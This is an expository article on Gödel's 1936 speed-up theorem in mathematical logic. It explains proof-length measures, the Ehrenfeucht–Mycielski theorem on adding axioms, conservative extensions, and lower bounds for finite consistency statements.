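# Gödel's speed-up theorem: how stronger formal systems shorten proofs

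## What Gödel claimed in 1936, and the terms needed to state it

Gödel's speed-up theorem is a result in mathematical logic about the lengths of proofs in pairs of axiom systems for arithmetic, one stronger than the other. Some theorems that both systems prove have much shorter proofs in the stronger one, and no computable function, however fast it grows, limits how much shorter. Kurt Gödel, the Austrian logician best known for his incompleteness theorems of 1931, announced the result in "Über die Länge von Beweisen" ("On the length of proofs"), a two-page note in the 1936 volume of a mathematical colloquium's proceedings. He compared arithmetic of each order with arithmetic of the next but gave no proof. Other logicians later supplied proofs, at first for a different measure of length or for special formulations of arithmetic. They also found the effect in many other pairs of theories, so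 the name now covers a small family of theorems.

### Formal theories and the orders of arithmetic

A formal theory is a set of axioms and rules of inference such that a computer can check whether a given text is a proof. Most work on proof length uses a format that goes back to David Hilbert, in which a proof is a list of formulas. Every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules, and the last line is the theorem. The main rule is modus ponens, by which B follows from A and A → B ("if A, then B"). A program checks the list by comparing each line with the axioms and the lines above it. Pudlak (1998), in *The Lengths of Proofs*, also requires that the time needed to check a proof, though not to find one, grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of the text.

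Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers. "First-order" means that its variables range only over numbers. Its vocabulary consists of 0, a symbol S for the successor of a number (the next number), addition, multiplication, equality and the usual logical signs, including ∀ for "every" and ∃ for "some". Six axioms state the basic facts: 0 is not the successor of any number, different numbers have different successors, x + 0 = x, x + S(y) = S(x + y), and two similar equations for multiplication. The remaining axioms come from induction, a template that yields one axiom for each formula A(x) of the language, and so infinitely many in all. Each states that if A holds of 0, and if A passes from each number to the next, then A holds of every number.

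Higher-order arithmetic keeps all this and adds variables for more kinds of object. Second-order arithmetic adds variables for sets of numbers, together with the comprehension scheme, which says that for any condition expressible in the language, there is a set of exactly the numbers that meet it. The condition may itself mention all sets of numbers. Third-order arithmetic adds sets of sets of numbers, with comprehension for those, and each higher order adds another level in the same way. Buss (2021), in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, writes Z_0 for PA, Z_1 for second-order arithmetic and in general Z_i for arithmetic of order i+1. Some other authors write Z_n for order n, which shifts every index by one.

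The new objects also make it possible to prove more about the old ones. Using sets of numbers, Z_1 can define what it means for a sentence of PA to be true. It can then prove, by induction on the length of a proof, that every theorem of PA is true, and hence that PA never proves a contradiction. Z_2 can do the same for Z_1, and so on for each higher system.

### Incompleteness and undecidability

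J. Barkley Rosser's stronger form of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that for every consistent theory containing a modest amount of arithmetic, there is an arithmetical sentence that the theory neither proves nor refutes. The sentence can be as simple as a Π1 sentence, which attributes some mechanically checkable property to every natural number. Goldbach's conjecture has this form, since a program can test whether any given even number is the sum of two primes.

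The second theorem gives a specific unprovable sentence. A fixed code turns formulas and proofs into numbers, so a statement about proofs becomes a statement about numbers. Pr_T(φ) is the arithmetical sentence stating that T has a proof of φ, and Con_T is the sentence stating that T has no proof of a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. If T is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, T does not prove Con_T. Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, proved both theorems in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every inference. For the second theorem, they assume only that T contains a fragment of PA with induction restricted to simple formulas, as PA and all the theories above it do. Z_1 therefore proves Con_PA, which PA cannot prove, Z_2 proves the consistency of Z_1, which Z_1 cannot prove, and each theory further up also proves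 arithmetical sentences that the one below it cannot.

In 1935 and 1936, Alonzo Church showed that several problems about formal systems are undecidable, meaning that they have no mechanical solution. Zach, in *Kurt Gödel and Computability Theory*, stresses how much that work owed to the methods of Gödel's 1931 paper. The result that matters for proof length is that if a theory T is consistent and contains basic arithmetic, no program can take any sentence as input, always halt, and answer correctly whether T proves it. The same holds after one adds axioms to T, as long as the enlarged theory is consistent and a program can still recognise its axioms.

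A program can still do half of the task. It can write out all texts in order of length, check whether each one is a proof in T, and report every theorem whose proof it finds. If a given sentence is a theorem of T, the program will eventually find a proof. Otherwise it will search forever, and its failure to find a proof so far never shows that there isn't one.

### Two measures of length

The symbol length of a proof is the number of symbols in it when it is written out in full. The step length is the number of lines, however long each line is. (Terminology varies. Krajíček (1989), in *On the Number of Steps in Proofs*, calls the symbol count simply "length".) A very short proof in PA that 0 + 0 = 0 illustrates both.

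| Step | Formula | Justification | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∀x(x+0=x) | axiom of PA | 9 |
| 2 | ∀x(x+0=x)→0+0=0 | logical axiom: what holds of everything holds of 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 0+0=0 | modus ponens, from steps 1 and 2 | 5 |

The step length is 3 and the symbol length is 29.

The same three lines also work for larger numbers. In the plainest notation, the number n is written as n copies of S followed by a 0. With this numeral in place of the first and last 0 of the equation, the three lines prove that n + 0 = n and contain 4n + 29 symbols. For n equal to one million, the proof has 4,000,029 symbols but still only three steps. Logicians often write numerals in a binary form instead, as *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) does. The length of the numeral then grows only like the logarithm of n, so the proof still gets longer as n increases, but more slowly.

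A proof never has more steps than symbols, but the number of steps doesn't limit the number of symbols. Because the alphabet is finite, only finitely many texts have 29 symbols or fewer, while infinitely many proofs have three steps. Much of the difficulty in the later history comes from this difference, since an argument that starts by going through all proofs up to a given length works if length is measured in symbols but fails if it is measured in steps.

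Step length also depends more heavily on what a theory accepts as a single step. The usual safeguard is to work with a schematic system, which has a finite list of axiom schemes and rules, each a template with slots for formulas. For pure logic, the Hilbert-style calculus that Pudlak lists has fifteen axiom schemes and three rules. PA adds a few equations and the induction scheme.

### Speed-up by a function

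Write ‖φ‖_T for the length of the shortest proof of φ in T, on whichever measure is in use. A theory S has speed-up over T by a function f when infinitely many sentences φ are theorems of both and satisfy

‖φ‖_T > f(‖φ‖_S).

If f(n) = 10n, the proofs in T are more than ten times as long. If f(n) = 2^n, a theorem whose proof takes 100 symbols in S needs more than 2^100 symbols in T, a number with 31 digits. Gödel's claim covers every computable f. A function is computable if some program calculates its value for every input and always halts. Some computable functions grow much faster than exponentials. One sends n to a tower of n twos, each the exponent of the one below, and others grow much faster than that.

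When f ranges over all computable functions, the definition could require just one exception for each f, meaning a theorem whose shortest proof in T exceeds the bound, instead of infinitely many. If some computable f had only finitely many exceptions, adding to f a constant as large as the length of the longest of their shortest proofs in T would give a computable function with no exceptions. So if every computable function has at least one exception, every computable function has infinitely many.

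One way to shorten the proof of a theorem is to add the theorem to the axioms, which reduces its proof to one line. If φ was already a theorem of T, the enlarged theory T + φ proves exactly what T proved, and proofs that used φ as a lemma become shorter too. Let c be the length of the shortest proof of φ in T. Any proof in T + φ becomes a proof in T if we replace the new axiom with those c symbols, so adding φ shortens no theorem's shortest proof by more than c. The same reasoning applies to any finite number of old theorems. Adding them as axioms saves at most a fixed amount on each proof, which is useful but far less than speed-up by every computable function.

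Adding all the theorems of T as axioms would give every theorem a one-line proof, but the result would not be a formal theory. To check a proposed one-line proof, a computer would have to decide whether the line is a theorem of T, which no algorithm can do in every case because T is undecidable.

The same fact shows that short theorems can have very long proofs. Suppose some computable function g bounded proof length in T, so that every theorem with n symbols had a proof with at most g(n) symbols. Then one could decide whether T proves a given sentence of n symbols by calculating g(n) and checking every text up to that length. The sentence would be a theorem exactly when one of those texts was a proof of it. This procedure would be very slow, but it would always halt with the right answer, and no such procedure exists. Hence, for every computable g, T has theorems whose shortest proofs are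 longer than g(n) symbols, where n is the length of the theorem.

This fact concerns one theory, whereas speed-up compares two. A sentence whose shortest proof in PA is enormous for its size might have an equally enormous shortest proof in Z_1, and the same argument shows that Z_1 also has theorems whose shortest proofs are enormous for their size. Speed-up requires the same sentence φ to be hard to prove in the weaker theory T and easy to prove in the stronger theory S. This is more demanding than requiring φ's shortest proof in T to be long compared with φ. A proof contains its theorem as the last line, so ‖φ‖_S is at least the length of φ, and a proof in T that is long compared with the shortest proof in S is also long compared with φ.

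Under symbol length, a bound always exists, even when no computable one does. Only finitely many theorems have proofs of n symbols or fewer in S. Among those that T also proves, take the one whose shortest proof in T is longest, and call the length of that proof F(n). When S has speed-up over T by every computable function, no program can compute F or any function that stays above it. Under step length, there may be no bound at all, because infinitely many theorems can have the same proof length in S while their shortest proofs in T grow without limit.

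### The note of 1936

*Some more curious inferences* (Ketland 2005) restates the claim and quotes from the English translation. In Buss's numbering, the claim is that for any i and any computable function f, there are infinitely many theorems φ of Z_i whose shortest proof in Z_i is longer than f(l), where l is the length of the shortest proof of φ in Z_{i+1}. Gödel added that moving to the next order makes it possible "to shorten, by an extraordinary amount, infinitely many of the proofs already available".

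The function f comes first in the claim and the theorems may depend on it, so a faster-growing f may call for different examples. The claim, as worded, also puts no limit on l. It guarantees that the proof in the higher system is short compared with the one in the lower system, but that proof may still be too long for anybody to write down.

Accounts differ on what Gödel meant by length. Zach says in passing that Gödel counted symbols. Buss, who has studied this text in more detail than anyone, states explicitly that Gödel counted steps and adds that he never provided a proof. Buss's reading is preferable, and it explains why a full proof took so long. The note reads like an announcement, and Cavagnetto (2008) calls it an abstract in *The Lengths of Proofs*. The German text and an English translation are in volume I of Gödel's *Collected Works* (1986), on pages 396 to 399, after an introductory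 note by the logician Rohit Parikh.

Gödel added a remark in proof, after the note had gone to the printer, and it influenced the history of computing more than the rest of the note. Church had just introduced the notion of a function computable in a formal system S. A function is computable in S if S has an expression for it with which S proves the right value for each input and no wrong one. According to Zach, Gödel observed that every function computable in a system of higher order is already computable in first-order arithmetic, so the stronger systems prove more theorems but do not compute more functions.

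An ordinary program can find f(m) by listing the proofs of S until one ends in an equation that gives the value at m. The program only needs to recognise proofs, which is the same mechanical task whether S is weak or strong. PA can describe every step of this search, so moving to a higher order of arithmetic adds no new computable functions. Church and, later, Gödel took this stability as evidence that the formal definition of a computable function captures the informal idea. It also means that the phrase "every computable function" in the note's main claim needs no index for the order of arithmetic. However, the programs that a theory can prove to halt on every input do change from one order to the next.

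Andrzej Mostowski in 1952, and Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski in 1971, proved the main claim for symbol length. Parikh proved the step-length version for first- and second-order arithmetic in 1973. Buss's *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh* reports that Parikh extended it to all orders in the introductory note of 1986. Jan Krajíček gave a proof for all orders in 1989. Parikh and Krajíček both used formulations of arithmetic without function symbols for addition and multiplication. Buss's *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (1994) gave the first publicly known proof for arithmetic in its usual form, with + and · as function symbols.

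### New theorems, shorter proofs and faster discovery

Gödel's note mentions two benefits of a stronger system. Such a system proves sentences that the weaker system cannot prove, as Z_1 proves Con_PA, and it gives shorter proofs of sentences that the weaker system can also prove. The first benefit is due to incompleteness, which Gödel had established in 1931. Only the second is speed-up, so every example of speed-up is a sentence that can be proved without the stronger axioms.

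A stronger system can shorten proofs of arithmetical sentences without proving any new ones. Ketland cites ACA_0, a version of second-order arithmetic whose comprehension scheme covers only conditions that do not quantify over sets. ACA_0 is a conservative extension of PA: it has more vocabulary and more axioms, but every arithmetical sentence it proves is already a theorem of PA. Even so, the shortest proof of such a sentence in PA may be vastly longer than the shortest in ACA_0. Conversely, Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski showed that a system that proves new theorems always gives speed-up as well, at least when proof length is measured in symbols.

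Neither benefit is a faster way to find proofs. A theorem on proof length shows that a short proof exists, but someone still has to find it. Blind search is impractical even for the toy proof of 0 + 0 = 0. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, there are 20^29 texts of 29 symbols, roughly 5 followed by 37 zeros. Mathematicians and programs find such proofs by other means, and the 1936 note does not address how well those means work in Z_1 compared with PA.

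Gödel returned to the question of search in a letter to John von Neumann dated 20 March 1956. He imagined a machine that receives a formula of first-order logic and a number n and decides whether the formula has a proof of n symbols, and asked how the running time of the best such machine grows with n. He thought it quite possible that the time grows only in proportion to n or to n². In that case, he wrote, a machine could take over a mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. Buss points out that such a machine would settle a famous problem of computer science by showing that P = NP, meaning that whenever a computer can check a solution quickly, it can also find one quickly. He also gives a lower bound, stated by Gödel without proof, under which the time must grow at least in proportion to n. With a machine of this kind for each order of arithmetic, the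 time needed to find a proof would track the length of the shortest proof, so shorter proofs would also be faster to find. Without such machines, finding a short proof in Z_1 can be as hard as writing out a long one in PA.

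## Why adding any unprovable axiom shortens some proofs beyond every computable bound

When length means the number of symbols, Gödel's claim has a proof that fits on one page. It follows from a theorem that Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski (1971), in *Abbreviating proofs by adding new axioms*, proved about adding a single axiom α to a theory T. Pudlak states it in roughly this form:

If T + ¬α is undecidable, then no computable function f satisfies ‖φ‖_T ≤ f(‖φ‖_{T+α}) for every theorem φ of T.

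The condition concerns ¬α ("not α"), although the axiom that shortens the proofs is α. The proof explains why.

### The proof

Suppose that some computable function f satisfies the inequality. We can assume that f never decreases, since otherwise we could replace f(n) with the largest of f(0), f(1), …, f(n). Let ψ be any sentence in the language of T, and consider the sentence α ∨ ψ ("α or ψ").

T proves α ∨ ψ exactly when T + ¬α proves ψ. If T proves α ∨ ψ, then ψ follows from it and the extra axiom ¬α. Conversely, if T + ¬α proves ψ, then T proves ¬α → ψ, because a proof can treat ¬α as an assumption instead of an axiom. This implication is logically equivalent to α ∨ ψ.

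T + α proves α ∨ ψ in three lines, whatever ψ is. Let a be the number of symbols in α and p the number in ψ.

| Step | Formula | Justification | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α | the new axiom | a |
| 2 | α→(α∨ψ) | logical axiom | 2a + p + 4 |
| 3 | α∨ψ | modus ponens, from steps 1 and 2 | a + p + 1 |

The total is 4a + 2p + 5, or slightly more if α or ψ needs brackets of its own. By the assumption about f, if T proves α ∨ ψ, it has a proof of at most f(4a + 2p + 5) symbols. A program could then decide whether T + ¬α proves ψ by calculating f(4a + 2p + 5), checking every text up to that length, and answering yes if one of them is a proof of α ∨ ψ in T and no otherwise. No such program can exist, because T + ¬α is undecidable. So for every computable f, some theorem of the form α ∨ ψ has a shortest proof in T that is longer than f(n), where n is the length of its shortest proof in T +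 α. Because this holds for every computable f, each f has infinitely many such theorems.

Since T + ¬α is undecidable, some of its theorems have proofs that are enormous compared with the theorems themselves. Calude and Staiger (2022), in *Long and short proofs*, show that for theories with enough arithmetic, no program can recognise exactly which theorems these are. If ψ is one of them, then α ∨ ψ also has no short proof in T, because adding a few lines to such a proof would give a proof of ψ in T + ¬α. In T + α, however, the length of the proof of α ∨ ψ depends only on the number of symbols in α and ψ, so adding α makes the proof far shorter.

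Although the argument is indirect, a program can find an example for any given f. It lists the theorems ψ of T + ¬α and, for each, checks whether T has a proof of α ∨ ψ with at most f(4a + 2p + 5) symbols. It eventually reaches a ψ for which T has no proof that short, though the search is infeasible in practice.

### Peano arithmetic with its consistency as an axiom

Let T be PA and α be Con_PA. If PA is consistent, it does not prove Con_PA. PA + ¬Con_PA is then consistent too, because deriving a contradiction from ¬Con_PA in PA would prove Con_PA. This theory includes the false axiom that PA proves a contradiction, but it is still a consistent extension of PA, so it is undecidable by Church's result. The theorem therefore applies, and PA + Con_PA has speed-up over PA by every computable function.

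These sentences have the form "PA is consistent, or ψ". With Con_PA as an axiom, such a sentence follows from its left half in three lines. PA alone cannot prove the left half, so a proof in PA has to derive ψ from the assumption that PA is inconsistent.

For many choices of ψ, PA has a fairly short proof of "Con_PA or ψ". For example, let ψ state that PA proves Goldbach's conjecture. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so PA can easily prove that either PA is consistent or it proves Goldbach's conjecture. The theorem guarantees that for some other choices of ψ there is no such short proof. Suppose that Con_PA takes 10,000 symbols when written in full and that ψ takes 500. The three-line proof that uses Con_PA as an axiom then has 41,005 symbols. If ψ is one of the exceptions for f(n) = 2^n, every proof of the same sentence in PA has more than 2^41,005 symbols, a number with over 12,000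 digits.

### Every theory that proves something new

The same argument applies to any proper extension of a theory that contains a little arithmetic. Robinson arithmetic, or Q, consists of PA's basic axioms without induction, plus an axiom stating that every number except 0 is a successor. Q is weak and cannot prove that x + y = y + x for all numbers. But it is essentially undecidable, which means that every consistent theory containing it is undecidable.

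Suppose that T contains Q and that S is a proper extension of T. Let α be any theorem of S that T does not prove. Then T + ¬α is consistent and contains Q, so it is undecidable. Even if α is not an axiom of S, it has a proof in S, with c symbols, say. Replacing the first line of the table with that proof gives a proof of α ∨ ψ in S with c + 3a + 2p + 5 symbols. Since c and a are fixed, the rest of the argument is unchanged, and S has speed-up over T by every computable function.

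The argument requires only that S proves α and contains ordinary logic, so S may have a richer language than T. Since Z_{i+1} proves Con_{Z_i} and Z_i does not, taking α = Con_{Z_i} gives Gödel's 1936 claim for every order, provided that length is counted in symbols. The argument does not work when length is counted in steps, and logicians needed other methods for that case.

### False axioms and inconsistent theories

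The theorem does not require the new axiom to be true. PA is sound, so it does not prove the false sentence ¬Con_PA. Adding this sentence as an axiom therefore also gives speed-up over PA by every computable function. The theorems with much shorter proofs now have the form "PA is inconsistent, or ψ", where ψ is a theorem of PA + Con_PA. PA proves all of them, and they are all true because ψ is true. PA + ¬Con_PA proves each one in three lines by deriving it from the false axiom ¬Con_PA.

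PA + Con_PA and PA + ¬Con_PA have speed-up over each other, because each proves a sentence that the other does not and the argument does not require S to contain T. Two theories that contradict each other can therefore each have vastly shorter proofs of some of the theorems they share, so speed-up is not evidence that an axiom is true.

Whether a reader can rely on the short proof depends on the added axiom. Someone who accepts that PA is consistent can take a proof in PA + Con_PA as establishing its conclusion. A proof in PA + ¬Con_PA establishes nothing by itself, because that theory also proves false sentences, including its own added axiom. To trust the conclusion, a reader would need another reason to think that PA proves it.

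The extreme case is when T + σ is inconsistent. Suppose T proves ¬σ. Then T + σ proves any sentence φ by applying modus ponens twice to a fixed proof of ¬σ, the axiom σ and the logical axiom ¬σ → (σ → φ). This proof has a fixed number of symbols plus three copies of φ. Every theorem of T whose shortest proof is very long for its size therefore gets a short proof in T + σ, but so does its negation.

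### The machine-checked version

Saitou and Noguchi included the theorem in their Lean 4 development. They measure a proof by its Gödel number, the natural number that encodes it, and write min_T(π) for the smallest Gödel number of a proof of π in T (or 0 if T does not prove π). T must contain IΣ_1, the fragment of PA with induction only for formulas stating that some number has a mechanically checkable property. Its axioms must also be definable in arithmetic in a form that corresponds to mechanical recognition. For such a theory, the statement is:

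If T does not prove σ, then for every computable function f there is a sentence π such that T proves π and f(min_{T+σ}(π)) < min_T(π).

The statement does not require σ to be true or even consistent with T, so it covers false axioms and axioms that T refutes. Saitou and Noguchi also proved a version for theories outside arithmetic, under the original condition that no program can decide provability in T + ¬σ. For arithmetic, they derive this condition from a machine-checked form of Church's theorem.

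Saitou and Noguchi give the example f(x) = 2^(x+1), which yields a sentence π for which min_{T+σ}(π) is less than the base-2 logarithm of min_T(π). In their coding, a proof with n characters has a Gödel number of roughly 2^n. So if the shortest proof of π in T + σ has n characters, the shortest proof in T has more than about 2^n. They acknowledge that the Gödel number is a questionable measure of a proof's complexity. The choice of measure doesn't affect this theorem, because a program can convert texts into numbers and back, so speed-up by every computable function on one measure implies the same on the other.

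### Why a conservative extension has a computable bound

A conservative extension may shorten proofs a great deal, but some computable function always limits how much. Le Houérou and Patey (2026) explain why in *Largeness notions and polytime translation for ∀Σ^0_3-consequences of RT^2_2*: if a sentence of the original language has a proof in the extension, an algorithm can convert that proof into the sentence's shortest proof in the original theory. The algorithm can simply search all texts in order of length, and the search always ends because the original theory proves the sentence.

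To calculate a bound for proofs of up to n symbols, a program lists all such proofs in the extension, searches for a proof in T of each conclusion in the old language, and takes the length of the longest proof it finds. If S is a proper extension of T, the same program eventually reaches a theorem of S that T does not prove and searches forever. It would have to skip such sentences, but it can't recognise them. T + α proves every sentence of the form α ∨ ψ, but T proves such a sentence only if T + ¬α proves ψ, and no program can decide for every ψ whether it does. IΣ_2 is a fragment of PA with induction for somewhat more complex formulas than IΣ_1. *A Note on the Decidability of the Necessity of Axioms* (2014) uses the same kind of reasoning to show that no program can tell which theorems of IΣ_2 are already theorems of IΣ_1.

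The computable bounds range from modest to gigantic. Le Houérou and Patey consider Ramsey's theorem for pairs, which states that if each pair of natural numbers is given one of two colours, there is an infinite set of numbers whose pairs all have the same colour. Any sentence up to a certain logical complexity that can be proved by adding this theorem to a weak fragment of second-order arithmetic can also be proved without it, and removing the theorem from a proof increases the length at most polynomially.

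Other speed-ups are exponential several times over. *Speedups for Presburger Arithmetic and Real Closed Fields* (Pakhomov and Daoud, 2026) compares two axiom systems for Presburger arithmetic, the decidable theory of the natural numbers with addition but no multiplication. One has the full induction scheme. The other replaces induction with an axiom for each prime p, stating that every number leaves one of the remainders 0, 1, …, p−1 on division by p. Both prove the same theorems. Pakhomov and Daoud construct short sentences stating that every number can be divided with remainder by every number up to 2^(2^n). With induction, the proofs grow only polynomially in n. Without it, a proof must use the axiom for some prime above 2^(2^n − 1), and that axiom alone has more than 2^(2^n − 1) symbols because it lists every possible remainder. So the speed-up is at least double exponential, and Pakhomov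 and Daoud show that it is at most triple exponential.

Gödel–Bernays set theory (GB) adds classes to the standard set theory ZF but proves nothing new about sets. According to Pudlak, a theorem with a GB proof of n symbols can have a shortest ZF proof whose length is a tower of twos with height proportional to √n, and Robert Solovay proved an upper bound of the same form.

*Lévy-Montague reflection is Π^1_1-conservative over WKL_0* (2026) mentions a far more extreme example, an extension of Q by second-order objects. Its speed-up exceeds every computable function for which second-order arithmetic can prove that some program calculating it always halts. For each such program, the extension has relatively short proofs that the program halts on particular inputs. In Q, a proof of the same fact must be about as long as the computation itself, up to a fixed adjustment that grows much more slowly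 than these functions. This speed-up also has a computable bound, but the bound is far too large to matter in practice.

### The exact condition for speed-up

Solomon (1978), in *Some results on measure independent Gödel speed-ups*, showed that S has speed-up over T by every computable function, whatever measure of proof length is used, if and only if no program can list the sentences that S proves and T neither proves nor refutes. When S is a consistent extension of T, these sentences are the theorems of S that T does not prove.

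If proof length is measured in symbols, a computable bound exists if and only if a program can list the new theorems. Suppose a program can list them. For any n, another program can take each proof in S of at most n symbols and search for a proof of its conclusion in T while waiting for the conclusion to appear on the list. One of the two must happen, so the search always ends, and the length of the longest proof it finds in T is a computable bound. Conversely, suppose that a computable function f bounds the lengths. A program can then go through the proofs in S and, for a proof of n symbols, check all proofs in T up to length f(n). If none has the same conclusion, T does not prove it, and the program adds it to the list.

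A conservative extension has no new theorems in the old language, so there is nothing to list and the bound is computable. The criterion also shows that the condition on T + ¬α is necessary. Let T be the theory of groups and α the axiom that some two elements do not commute, so that T + ¬α is the theory of commutative groups. T is undecidable, but T + ¬α is decidable. T proves a sentence exactly when both T + α and T + ¬α prove it, so a program can check whether T proves a given theorem of T + α by checking whether T + ¬α proves it. Some computable function therefore bounds the speed-up, even though α adds new theorems.

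Royer (1989), in *Two recursion theoretic characterizations of proof speed-ups*, asked the same question about a chosen set A of sentences. He measured proof length by something close to the number of characters, not lines. He called S speedable over T on A if sentences in A alone give speed-up by every computable function. He showed that S is speedable over T on A exactly when no program can list a set of sentences that includes every sentence provable in S but not in T and excludes every sentence in A.

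Therefore, no explicit sequence of theorems of T can serve as the example for every computable function at once. A program that can recognise the members of the sequence can also list all the sentences outside it, including everything that S proves and T does not, so S is not speedable on the sequence. An explicit sequence, such as one of sentences about the absence of short contradictions, can still give a speed-up that exceeds a particular function chosen in advance.

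### Artificial sentences

The theorems with shortened proofs are disjunctions that no mathematician would have a reason to state, and the speed-up theorem doesn't imply that any sentence of independent interest is among them. For any finite collection of theorems of T, such as all those ever published, a constant function bounds the lengths of their shortest proofs. The new axiom could therefore shorten some proofs beyond every computable bound without shortening the proof of any theorem in that collection.

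A theorem whose shortest proof is long isn't necessarily deep, either. Calude and Staiger discuss a 1976 result by Juris Hartmanis that applies to theories such as PA. In their version, for any computable function f, one can construct an infinite set of theorems and a program that recognises them, such that each theorem's shortest proof has length at least f(m), where m is the memory the program uses on that theorem. Someone who knows the program is correct can confirm these theorems easily, even though their formal proofs are enormous.

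Pudlak finds the theorem of Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski discouraging for research on important open problems. Suppose someone showed that a statement such as P ≠ NP had no proof in ZF short enough to write down. That would not necessarily explain why nobody had found a proof, because there might still be a short one in ZF + Con_ZF, whose extra axiom most people who use ZF would accept. The theorem gives no way to tell whether there is. Pudlak suggests that it makes more sense to study weaker theories as well, and to find out which are adequate for which problems.

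## Explicit sentences with long proofs: statements that no short contradiction exists

The theorem of Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski guarantees speed-up by every computable function, but finding one of its examples takes an infeasible search. For a function chosen in advance, one can often write down a sentence, or a sequence of sentences, about the lengths of proofs in T. Each such sentence provably has only long proofs in T but has a short proof in T + Con_T.

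### A sentence about its own shortest proof

A googol is 10^100, and a googolplex is 10 to the power of a googol. Let G be this sentence:

PA has no proof of this sentence shorter than a googolplex symbols.

Arithmetic has no words for "this sentence", so G refers to itself through Gödel's diagonal lemma. For any property of numbers that PA can express, the lemma gives a sentence S that PA proves equivalent to "the code number of S has this property". For G, the property is being the code number of a sentence with no PA proof shorter than a googolplex symbols. PA can define powers, so G can contain a short expression for a googolplex instead of all its digits.

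If PA is consistent, G is true. Suppose PA had a proof of G with fewer than a googolplex symbols. Checking that proof is a finite calculation, and PA can reproduce any such calculation, so PA would also prove that G has a proof this short, which is the negation of G. A consistent theory cannot prove both G and its negation, so G has no proof this short, which is what G states.

PA proves G. Only finitely many texts have fewer than a googolplex symbols, so a proof in PA can check each one, show that none is a proof of G, and conclude that G holds. This proof is far longer than a googolplex symbols because it checks each text separately. Shorter proofs exist, but because G is true, they all have at least a googolplex symbols. The observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms, so nobody could write one down.

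PA + Con_PA has a much shorter proof of G. The argument that G is true used only the consistency of PA and facts about checking proofs that PA can establish. PA therefore proves "if Con_PA, then G", and with Con_PA as an axiom, G follows by modus ponens. The formal proof is long by everyday standards because it includes the coding of proofs as numbers, but the googolplex appears in it only as a short expression. If we replaced the googolplex with a stack of a thousand tens, each the exponent of the one below, the shortest proof in PA would exceed that length too, while the proof in PA + Con_PA would stay about the same length.

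Without the limit on length, G would be Gödel's sentence "PA has no proof of this sentence", which PA cannot prove at all. Pudlák (2017), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, describes the general version, "I do not have a T-proof of length ≤ n", and how it helps prove lower bounds for sentences that do not refer to themselves.

### The lower bound for Con_T(n)

The explicit sentences are the finite consistency statements. For each n, Con_T(n) is the statement that T has no proof of a contradiction that is n symbols long or shorter. A finite search can confirm this, so a consistent T that contains basic arithmetic proves Con_T(n) for each particular n, even though it does not prove Con_T, which covers all n.

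Monroe (2026), in *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints*, traces interest in the length of these proofs to Gödel, who suggested using them to revisit Hilbert's programme. Zach explains in *Hilbert's Program Then and Now* that Hilbert wanted to formalise classical mathematics and then prove, using only elementary "finitary" reasoning about symbols, that no contradiction can arise. The second incompleteness theorem rules this out in its original form. A short elementary proof that no proof of a contradiction exists below some enormous length would still be a practical substitute, since nobody will ever write a longer one.

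Harvey Friedman proved a lower bound in 1979. Pavel Pudlák, who also wrote the survey *The Lengths of Proofs*, published a proof in 1986. The theorem is:

If T is consistent, contains enough arithmetic and has axioms that a program can recognise in polynomial time, then there is a number ε > 0 such that every proof of Con_T(n) in T has more than n^ε symbols.

Robinson arithmetic, Q, is enough arithmetic for the lower bound on proof length to hold. When n is written in binary, the length of the sentence Con_T(n) is a constant plus a multiple of log n, so the lower bound is exponential in the length of the sentence.

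The proof follows Gödel's proof of the second incompleteness theorem but also keeps count of the symbols. The sentence Pr_T(n, φ) states that T has a proof of φ with at most n symbols. The count relies on the fact that whenever Pr_T(n, φ) is true, T can prove it in roughly n^k symbols, where k is fixed. The proof in T writes out the code of the short proof and verifies, a few digits at a time, that it encodes a correct proof.

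1. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence δ_n that T proves equivalent to ¬Pr_T(n, δ_n). The proof of this equivalence has at most some fixed power of log n symbols, because n appears only as a binary numeral.
2. Suppose T had a proof of δ_n with at most n symbols. T could then prove Pr_T(n, δ_n) in about n^k symbols and, by step 1, derive ¬δ_n. Together with the proof of δ_n, this would give a contradiction in at most c·n^k symbols, for some constant c. Since T is consistent, every proof of δ_n has more than n symbols.
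3. T can carry out the reasoning of step 2 for all n at once. It proves that if δ_n has a proof with at most n symbols, then T has a contradiction with at most c·n^k symbols. Equivalently, Con_T(c·n^k) implies ¬Pr_T(n, δ_n), and hence δ_n. For any particular n, substituting its numeral into this general result gives a proof of the implication whose length is again at most a power of log n.
4. Let L be the length of the shortest proof of Con_T(c·n^k) in T. Adding the implication from step 3 gives a proof of δ_n with L symbols plus a power of log n. By step 2, this total is more than n, so L is more than n minus a power of log n.
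5. Let m = c·n^k. Then n = (m/c)^(1/k), so a proof of Con_T(m) needs nearly (m/c)^(1/k) symbols. For large m, this is more than m^ε for any ε below 1/k. Choosing ε a little smaller takes care of small m and of numbers that are not exactly of the form c·n^k.

A more efficient way of verifying proofs inside T improves the bound by making k smaller. If k were 2, a proof of Con_T(10^12) would need close to a million symbols, ignoring constants. The self-referential sentences avoid this loss. Every proof of G in PA has at least a googolplex symbols, whereas for Con_PA(googolplex) the theorem gives a lower bound of only a googolplex to the power ε. Even with ε = 1/1000, that is 10^(10^97) symbols.

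The second incompleteness theorem follows from the bound. If T proved Con_T, it could prove Con_T(n) by substituting n for the variable, which takes a number of symbols proportional to log n. For large n, this is less than n^ε.

### A proof shorter than exhaustive search

The sentence Con_T(n) states that no proof of a contradiction in T has n or fewer symbols. Checking every text of up to n symbols gives a proof of Con_T(n) whose length is exponential in n. Friedman asked whether T has proofs of these sentences of polynomial length, and in 1986 Pudlák showed that many theories do.

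Z_1 proves the consistency of PA by defining truth for PA's sentences. T cannot define truth for all its own sentences, because Alfred Tarski showed that no consistent theory of this kind can. But T can define truth for sentences of limited depth, where depth measures how many connectives and quantifiers are nested inside one another. A proof with n symbols contains no formula of depth greater than n, so a definition of truth up to depth n is enough for such a proof.

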